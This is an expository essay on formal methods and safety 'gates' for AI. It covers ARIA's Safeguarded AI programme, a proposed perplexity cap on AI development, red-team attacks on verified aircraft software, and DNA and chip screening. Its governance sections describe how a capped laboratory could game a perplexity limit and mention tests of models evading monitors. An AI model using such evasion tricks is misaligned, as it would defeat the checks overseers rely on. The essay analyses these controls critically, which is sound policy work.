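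The demonstration was meant to change what governments and companies thought possible. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, modelled their choice as a game in which each player decides whether to commit to a long period of using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He supposed that people expected such systems to take 30 years of research and to yield 3 percent of the value of unconstrained AI, in which case nobody would commit. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent, each player would have good reason to commit as long as the others did. The plan therefore needed a global scientific consensus as well as working gates.

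In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, Dalrymple cancelled the competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools that such models would use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

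ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had set out to show a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If anyone can use a powerful model through a chat window, a gatekeeper that controls only a few carefully managed systems doesn't address most of the danger. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

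In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a rewritten plan with the same title as Dalrymple's, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme would instead try to make society more resilient. By November it was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which ranged from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

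The changes moved the gates later in the graph. Dalrymple's original gatekeeper would have surrounded the powerful AI itself, near the start of many routes. It could have covered a large share of the risk, but only if every developer of such AI had agreed to use one. A verified firewall protects an attacker's target, near the end of a route. It covers far less of the risk, but a water company can install one without waiting for an international agreement.

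A sceptic can point out that the programme gave up on persuading rival governments and companies to adopt gatekeepers, which was the step nobody could formalize. The plan to stop dangerous research with a theorem prover ended in a similar step. High coverage therefore depends on persuasion and institutional design, and the gates don't make decisions about them any less important. The sceptic can add that ARIA retreated from power grids to software, where the world model is simplest.

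A defender can answer that ARIA made these changes for reasons other than its researchers' failure to write a specification or find a proof. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning competition because AI was improving faster than expected, and proofs about software have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote over three million lines of proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

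The sceptic is more convincing on coverage, because the original plan needed widespread adoption and the people running it no longer expect that in time. The history provides much less evidence about whether gates on physical systems would work, since ARIA changed course before the planned demonstrations could test them. Even for software, Ammann wrote in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, that getting the specification and its assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

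## The view that part of a judgement can be formalized

People who take a middle position in the dispute think that formal methods can improve a decision even when nobody could formalize all of it, and that the part these methods can handle grows over time. They see it as normal, and not much of a problem, that the hospital that wanted to sort its waiting list could specify how to order patients by score but not who ought to wait.

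### How the line moves

Gorry and Scott Morton argued that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves as people understand particular decisions better. Their example was restocking. In most companies, a well-paid middle manager once decided when to reorder parts and how many to order, and the manager's skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971, a formula did this better than most people, at least on average and for standard items.

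It is the same formula that gave an order of 200 parts for the warehouse with a demand of 1,200 parts a year, a cost of $50 per order and a cost of $3 to keep a part for a year. If the warehouse orders Q parts at a time, it places 1,200/Q orders a year and holds Q/2 parts on average, so its yearly cost in dollars is

50 × 1,200/Q + 3 × Q/2.

Larger orders shrink the first term and raise the second, and the total is lowest where the two are equal. At 200 parts, each is $300 and the total is $600. A manager who always orders 300 parts pays $650. A manager who alternates between orders of 100 and 300 parts averages the right amount but pays $675, so inconsistency alone adds $75. The formula also works fairly well with inaccurate inputs. If keeping a part really costs $6 a year, twice the estimate, orders of 200 cost only about 6 percent more than orders of the best possible size.

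The American engineer Ford Harris published the formula in 1913, but managers went on reordering by judgement for decades. So having the mathematics wasn't enough to make the decision structured. Companies presumably also needed good records of demand and a practical way to apply the formula to thousands of parts.

Gorry and Scott Morton put scheduling jobs on machines on the unstructured side, and the mathematics for it really was missing. Two researchers published a small test problem with ten jobs and ten machines in 1963, and nobody proved which schedule was shortest until 1989. An ordinary computer can now find that schedule and prove it optimal in seconds.

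Gorry and Scott Morton expected managers to keep having work, because they thought ten new problems would be waiting for every one solved. They offered no evidence for this ratio, but if it is even roughly right, the number of formalized decisions can rise indefinitely without their share rising. Formalizing a decision may also make it less consequential. Once every competitor restocks by formula, a company can't get ahead by restocking well, and the decisions that still need its managers' judgement set it apart.

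### Simple rules and expert judgement

Restocking is an easy case because parts on a shelf behave predictably, but psychologists have found that simple rules also do well at making predictions about people. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues gathered 136 studies in which clinicians and a mechanical rule, usually a statistical formula, predicted the same outcomes, such as a diagnosis or a patient's response to treatment. The rule was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65. On average the rules were about 10 percent more accurate.

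Part of the reason is the inconsistency that cost the warehouse $75. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had each judged 861 patients from personality test results. The formula was usually a little more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it weighted the evidence the same way every time. This supports Gorry and Scott Morton's call for companies to model their managers' judgement.

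Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started this line of research, also gave the standard example of when to override a formula. A formula may predict very well whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. But experts who are free to override a formula tend to see exceptions in too many cases, and their overrides often make the predictions worse.

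All these studies concern judgements that people make repeatedly and whose results they eventually learn. Otherwise, nobody could have fitted the formulas or found out who was right. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a rule that gives every relevant factor equal weight often does nearly as well as one with carefully estimated weights, but someone still has to know which factors are relevant. Doctors can learn this from thousands of earlier patients, but the laboratory with two untried lines of research has no such record.

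### Structure for decisions that happen once

In 2019 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two writers on strategy, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed a procedure for such one-off decisions. A board considering whether to buy another company first lists the handful of things the decision should depend on, such as the quality of the target's managers or the savings from combining the two firms. Different people then assess each item separately, based on facts, and score it against comparable deals. The board discusses the scores one at a time, and discusses whether to buy only after going through them all. The directors then make the decision using their judgement, not a formula that combines the scores.

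Kahneman had tried the idea in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers used to talk freely with each recruit, and their predictions of how well the recruit would do were nearly worthless. He made them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes and giving an overall impression. The average of the six scores and the overall impression were about equally accurate, and both predicted performance much better than the old interviews had.

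This last result is the best support for the middle position, because formalizing part of the judgement seems to have improved the part that remained informal. But it comes from interviews with thousands of recruits. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony relied on research into hiring and had no comparable trial on acquisitions. Such a trial would need many companies to decide with and without the procedure, and then years to see how the deals turned out. A program could check whether the board followed the procedure, for instance whether every score was in before anyone proposed a verdict, but not whether the board had listed the right things.

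### Advice that comes with a certificate

ARIA's May 2026 plan, which followed the programme's change of course, proposes a more formal kind of help. Ammann calls it certified decision support. Her example is a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees that people can check relative to a formal model. The possible uses she lists include running electricity grids, managing stock, supplying vaccines, sorting hospital patients by urgency and planning research.

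Suppose a clinic uses between 80 and 120 doses of a vaccine each week, and a delivery takes up to three weeks. A tool could recommend reordering whenever the stock falls to 360 doses and attach a proof that this will last until the delivery arrives, since three weeks at 120 doses is 360. In an epidemic the clinic might use 200 doses a week, which would make the model's assumptions false, as the stronger heater did. Ammann's plan includes software that checks for this and could warn the clinic in the first week. An epidemiologist has to judge whether 120 is a safe maximum, and a health minister has to decide whether the doses in this clinic's fridge would do more good elsewhere.

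Guarantees of this kind can also be probabilistic. Ammann suggests, for example, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if nobody acted. This is useful for consequential decisions, because doing nothing is rarely safe either. But it also requires predicting the results of doing nothing, which no one will observe once someone acts.

Ammann expects that verifiers of scientific models of epidemics, the climate or the economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Nobody can prove that a model of next winter's influenza is right, but a checker might discover that it predicts hospital admissions by assuming 5 percent of patients need a bed and plans staffing by assuming 2 percent. Knowing this would help a minister who relies on the model. Consistency is a much weaker property than correctness, though, because both parts could use 2 percent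 when the true figure is 5. The same sort of check could catch a project in a research plan that is due to start before the result it depends on, but it would pass a well-ordered plan to study something pointless.

### Turning intentions into specifications

Ammann, like Kleppmann, expects specifications to matter more as AI takes over the proofs. Part of her programme aims to help people write them, including when their knowledge is tacit or when several parties each hold a piece of it. Shuvendu Lahiri, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, uses the term *intent formalization* for translating what people mean into something a machine can check. In March 2026 he described it as a grand challenge for reliable coding in the age of AI agents.

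The difficulty appears in very small tasks. Someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. In 2024 a team that included Lahiri tested a tool that finds such ambiguities, shows the user an input and an output, and asks whether the output is right. Each answer rules out some candidate programs and becomes part of the specification. In automated tests, where a reference solution answered in place of a user, up to five questions raised the share of tasks that the model got right at the first attempt by about 46 percentage points on average. In a small study, 15 programmers judged AI-written code more accurately with the tool.

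Another team that included Lahiri had language models turn plain-English descriptions of software into checks that the output must pass. These checks caught 64 bugs from real Java projects. This result and the back-translation method that Amster and colleagues tested suggest that AI can help with the second of the four conditions for formalizability, that a specification should capture what people want.

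This help depends on the user being able to tell which output is right. Most people can do that for a list of numbers. But they may have no settled answer for a tool to extract when asked whether they would accept a 3 percent higher risk of a blackout in return for cheaper electricity, and their answer may change if the question mentions hospitals. Ammann's plan includes research on how groups of people could deliberate about acceptable risks, and on formulas for combining their preferences. Those formulas would be subject to the limits Arrow proved for voting unless they found a way round them, for example by including how strongly people feel about the options as well as how they rank them.

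### A speed limit for AI, measured in perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed formalizing part of one of the largest decisions anyone faces, how fast to develop more capable AI. The proposal uses a number called *perplexity*. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Testers then give it N tokens of text that it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each correct token. Its log-perplexity, also called its *loss*, is

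−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Lower values are better for both log-perplexity and perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in AI comes mainly from better prediction of this kind, and that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He suggests that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he says he doesn't know what they will be.

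OpenAI also published its own figures for 13 models, measured on the company's internal code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. People had argued for months in vague terms about whether progress was speeding up, and this precise measure showed that it was.

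Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. They wrote that limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. A program can instantly compare a model's perplexity with a limit, but these three questions are about institutional design.

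Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to show how much this omission matters. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

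| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the losses in the table are OpenAI's own. Mowshowitz, who likes the measure, reads the same data similarly in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in between must have come from something other than pretraining.

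Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do and no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound. The gate on the heater worked because the engineers knew the most the heater could do in a minute. Loss gives only a rough minimum for a model's abilities, and later training can add a great deal to them.

How much a limit would slow progress is partly an empirical question. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore leave at least about half the pace of progress, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. Halving the pace might still be very useful. But these laboratories were under no cap, and a capped laboratory would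 put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover. Kaplan expects this, and worries that heavier reinforcement learning could be less safe. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds from the same reply that laboratories could spend the wait finding better ways to train, and capabilities might then jump when the limit loosened.

The number is also easy to manipulate. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 1,170. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,800 has a log-perplexity of 0.65 and appears to be beyond Pachocki's danger zone. Regulators could fix this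 by dividing by the number of characters instead. A deliberate trick would be harder to counter. Ivanov imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

Governments have already had this experience with another partial measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that capability came from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. A 2023 US presidential order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that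 advanced the frontier.

Perplexity worked well for researchers when they used it only to make forecasts, because a laboratory that distorted its own forecasts would mislead only itself. A binding limit on perplexity would give laboratories a reason to distort it, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. The restocking formula never had this problem because counting the parts on a shelf doesn't change them.

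If loss is a lower bound on capability, a very low loss is good evidence that a model needs extra tests before anyone uses it, but a high loss is no evidence that it can skip them. An agreement could therefore reasonably require extra tests for models below the limit, although a laboratory could still avoid them by inflating its loss. An agreement that counted every model above the limit as safe would replace the goal with the measure, and o3 would have passed.

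Kaplan would use several measures together: a score for capability after all training, tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the laboratories to verify the results. Like the separate scores on Kahneman's list, these measures are harder to distort together than individually, but someone still has to weigh them against each other when they conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a simpler rule, under which laboratories would wait a fixed number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. Anyone with access to the records could count the days, but the laboratories would still have to agree on how many days and on which models advance the frontier.

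## Whether chokepoints can be specified and made to hold

A laboratory could get round a limit on perplexity by improving its models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. People could get round a gate on a DNA synthesizer or a chip, either by finding a harmful act that its rule permits or by defeating the device. In the formula for the risk that gates leave behind, s and h are the chances of these two failures. Software offers the best evidence about both, because engineers have built verified systems and then let professionals attack them.

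### Aircraft under attack

In 2012 the US military's research agency, DARPA, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme for DARPA, describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). A "red team" of professional penetration testers first spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

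The programme's engineers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code and proved three things about it. The code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which rules out many common attacks. It discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motors. The engineers could write these rules without knowing who might attack or why. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not disrupt the quadcopter by radio.

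For the next round, the engineers added software they had not verified. The quadcopter and Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter, each got a computer running seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, which divided the computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran ordinary Linux, with a camera application on the quadcopter. This time the red team started with full administrator rights on the Linux side. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of their partition or affect the flight. DARPA (2025) reports that they later repeated the attack on Little Bird in the air, with two test pilots aboard, and failed again, and that nobody has successfully hacked the system since.

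In effect, seL4 was a gate inside the computer. Nobody had to specify good camera software, because the camera software could not reach the controls. The engineers later added a verified *geofence*, which keeps the aircraft inside a set area regardless of what the rest of its software does. In the final demonstration, Little Bird stayed in its zone both when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious code and when a camera arrived with malicious code already installed.

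These are the defenders' best results, and they suggest that h can be low for a small, well-chosen gate. But one team's failure over six weeks is weak evidence of what a government could do in two years. The proofs cover even attacks that nobody tried, but only while their assumptions hold, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked and that outside attackers never touched it. The message rule also has a gap of the kind that s measures, because an aircraft that acts on every message with the right credentials will act on messages from anyone who has stolen them.

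### Errors at the edge of the proof

*What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, lists what they take on trust. The list includes the hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the Arm version, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the correct behaviour of any device that can write directly to memory. The proof that secrets can't leak between programs also leaves out timing channels, in which the time an operation takes can reveal a secret. This gap matters because in 2018 researchers showed, with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, that most modern processors could leak secrets through timing.

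A proof for one type of processor also doesn't automatically hold for another. In August 2026, 17 years after the first seL4 proof, Proofcraft (2026) finished the proof about secrets for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use. The company, which maintains and extends the kernel's proofs, had in June verified a version of the kernel for machines such as cars, where critical and less critical tasks share a computer, but so far only on the RISC-V design.

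In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for mistakes in assumptions like these. They found 16 bugs in three verified research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and 11 in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. One server relied on a client's whole request arriving in a single read, and crashed when only part of it did. Another relied on the network never losing or duplicating a message, but used a communication method that allows both. Two of the tool bugs could let incorrect programs pass verification.

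Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes. They found 16, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and mature unverified systems have many bugs in them. Proof had confined the errors to specifications, tools and connecting code, often only a few hundred lines, and a testing kit that focused on those places could detect 13 of the 16. Three prototypes are a small sample, but compilers show the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues recount that a tool that generates random test programs had found 325 bugs in C compilers by 2011. In CompCert, the verified compiler, the bugs were in a part not yet verified and in the model of the hardware. Six years of processor time revealed no case of its verified core producing wrong code.

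A more recent example is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents wrote with a proof that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent, Claude, attacked it for a weekend in April 2026 without knowing that anyone had verified it. More than 105 million test runs revealed no memory errors in the program's own code, but they revealed one in the software that runs every Lean program. They also revealed a flaw in the part that opens archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. A 156-byte file labelled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash it. The main theorem concerns files that the library itself has compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

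An attacker who knows what a proof doesn't cover will attack that part first. It therefore helps to keep a gate small, because its designers then have fewer connections to get wrong.

### Systems that have a specification

Whether anyone can write a gate's rule depends on the kind of system the gate guards. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a firm that does verification research under contract, illustrates this with another story about aliens. If they threatened to destroy humanity unless it verified GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year, enough money and mathematicians could probably do it, because people already know how to verify a compiler. If they demanded a verified web browser instead, humanity would fail, because nobody could say precisely what a web browser is.

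According to Galois, specifications are most useful when they are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, when they describe a system with a clear boundary, when designers and users agree on them, and when they still apply after small changes to the system. Compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptographic libraries fit this description. A compiler, for example, must produce a program that behaves as its source code specifies.

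The PDF format has a published standard and billions of devices can open it, but PDF readers don't strictly enforce the standard. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in its own way. Galois found that most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. The firm spent several years on a formal specification for a DARPA project, but the result matches neither what real readers do nor what its writers think readers should do.

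Some of the easiest systems to specify are among the most important for security. A flaw in a compiler can affect every program it builds, a flaw in a kernel can expose everything on the machine, and a flaw in cryptographic code can expose everyone's messages. This counts against the sceptics if importance is judged by how much harm a failure could do. They can answer that Galois calls such systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche", and that browsers and PDF readers are important too, because attackers often get in through them.

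For a gate, though, a partial specification may be enough. Fisher and colleagues list Quark, a browser with limited features, among the systems that researchers had already verified. Its designers put the complicated display software behind a small verified program that controls its access to everything else. They proved, for example, that one tab can't interfere with another, but they did not specify how the browser should display a page. As on the helicopter, the rule applies to the boundary and leaves what happens behind it unspecified.

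### What the cheap proofs of 2026 cover

Galois predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck for lack of specifications. Anthropic and a company called Theorem partly avoided this problem for the 123 open-source libraries they verified. Many such libraries already have *fuzz harnesses*, small programs that feed a library random data to see if it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each harness into a theorem stating that the program never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proof. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) reports that the work covered 239 harnesses and that a typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

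Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually tries just one way of using a library. Suppose a library lets programs read a 64-byte file in pieces, but mistakenly checks each request against the size of the whole file instead of what remains. A harness that opens the file, reads once and closes it will never crash, and a proof of this will be correct. But a program that reads 40 bytes and then another 40 will get 16 bytes from beyond the end of the file. Lim and colleagues wrote this example as an illustration, so it shows what such proofs can miss but not how often. They propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls. It is harder to prove things about these harnesses, so Lim and colleagues have published them for 29 libraries as a challenge.

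The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports a similar case in the standard library of the Rust programming language. Growth in handwritten specifications had stalled by October 2025, with only a small fraction of the library covered. Engineers at Amazon then built a tool that automatically sets up a check for every eligible function, which brought a roughly tenfold increase. General rules, such as that a program must not misuse memory, can be applied to almost any code without anyone writing a new specification, but what a particular function is meant to do still has to be specified separately.

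People and AI systems make mistakes when they write those more specific requirements. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, lets the agents prove that a specification is faulty, and they found 38 defects in 9 of its 43 projects. In one, a rule required a function to reject the character "=" and another required it to accept the same character, so no program could satisfy both. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the specification behind a verified library for ML-KEM, a new lattice-based encryption standard, and a third error in one of the library's proofs. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's maker, which had just said that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

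AI can help with specifications, but perhaps less than with proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) cites a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of plain-English descriptions into a formal planning language. The survey goes back to 2022, so newer models may well do better. Having two systems check each other also works less well for specifications than for proofs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), on AI agents that build verified checkers, explains that using different proof checkers limits the errors they share, but specifications have no such safeguard. Independent reviewers who looked for concrete counterexamples did find mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed.

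AI is finding flaws in ordinary software much faster than people can repair them. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, though the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company privately reports the flaws Claude finds so that maintainers can fix them before the details are published. VulnCheck counted 217 of these flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed, although some reports are recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that are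 not yet recorded as fixed.

Many maintainers are volunteers. The Atlantic Council notes that AI and technology companies gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help them cope with the reports. The backlog gives anyone building a gate a reason to verify a small part that can protect itself from the rest, like seL4 on the helicopter, because the rest will have known flaws for a long time.

### From software to the physical world

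A gate on a laboratory machine must do more than run its program correctly. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to, makes this point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. The tool guaranteed nothing about the landing itself, or even about how the software would behave if a transistor broke.

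About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20 percent of the risk of failure to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

This is a good argument against treating verified software as a verified mission, but a proof that covers only part of the risk could still remove that part. A lander also has a harder job than a gate, because it can't refuse to land once it has reached the atmosphere. A synthesizer can refuse an order and leave everyone as safe as before, though refusing is useful only if the machine can tell which orders to refuse.

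In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing tool, makes a more general objection to proofs about the physical world. He argues that a proof based on a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. This can still help if the model is easier to check than the original claim. With the heater, the engineers only had to confirm its maximum output, and they could use a thermometer to find out if they were wrong. In biology, the model is often harder to check than the original claim.

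### DNA orders

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a DNA synthesizer to require proof that its product was safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists still don't know what much of the material in human cells does. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the leading edge of the field simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all far more complicated.

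Ammann's narrower test, whether a virus can get into human cells, is a vastly smaller problem. It would require modelling only pairs of proteins in a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. Biologists estimate that human cells have roughly 3,000 kinds of surface protein between them, so a virus with 30 proteins would give about 90,000 pairs to check.

But each of those checks needs a reliable upper limit, like the heater's maximum output, and programs that predict how proteins fit together give only a best estimate. That estimate may be very accurate on average and still be wrong about the one pair that matters. The model would also have to include more than proteins, because some viruses, such as influenza, attach to sugars on the cell. A virus that can't infect people may still destroy crops or livestock.

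The critics are therefore right about the rule that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, and about what anyone can prove today. They are wrong if they mean that every useful biological guarantee requires a simulated body. Ammann has shown that answering a narrower question would be enough for one important class of harm, though not that anyone can answer it with certainty.

Companies that make DNA already use a much simpler rule. They compare each order with a list of sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins. A program can do this in seconds without predicting what any sequence would do in a body, and a proof could establish that it never overlooks an exact match. The possible rules fail in different ways:

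| Rule for the synthesizer | What the checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make only what is safe for people | A model of the human body | Nobody can build the model |
| Make nothing that can enter human cells | Upper limits on how viruses and cells interact | Nobody knows the limits, and the rule blocks some useful therapies |
| Make nothing on a list of known dangers | The list | It permits dangers missing from the list |
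| Make only approved sequences | A board's decisions | It blocks new research until the board approves it |

In practice, companies also look for sequences that closely resemble dangerous ones, because an altered sequence may still be dangerous. They then have to decide how close a resemblance to flag. Flagging fainter resemblances catches more dangerous sequences but gives staff many more harmless orders to review. Some correctly flagged orders come from scientists developing vaccines. Whether a customer has a good reason for an order cannot be settled by a list, so a person has to decide.

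A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that updated screening programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the altered sequences that the researchers, using computer predictions, considered most likely to remain harmful. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them DNA from a dangerous virus that screening was meant to catch. Unlike the Microsoft study, the MIT test covered how companies ran their screening and what they did with the results, so a good rule can reduce s without reducing h much.

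The law has not done much about it either. A US framework published in 2024 required scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders, but did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a revised framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. A determined attacker would look for a company outside the group.

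### Chips and their owners

Some useful rules for AI chips need much less science. A government that allows a company to export chips to one country may want to know that they have not moved to another. A chip can help to prove this if it contains a secret key. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers in time T can be no further away than

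d = cT/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur has a licence for the chips and the server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. If a reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of Singapore. A chip in Beijing, almost 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 30 milliseconds to reply. This is a sound over-approximation of the kind that biology lacks. A slow network can delay a reply, so the check may wrongly reject an honest owner, but no trick with the network can make a distant chip look close.

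Usage limits can also be based on the most that a chip could compute. A chip that performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days. If it needs a new signed licence every 30 days, the issuer knows the most it can have done under each licence. A thousand such chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US order, since revoked, required a report. Engineers could prove that the chip's control program never continues without a valid licence, but they could not prove that 10²⁶ is the right limit.

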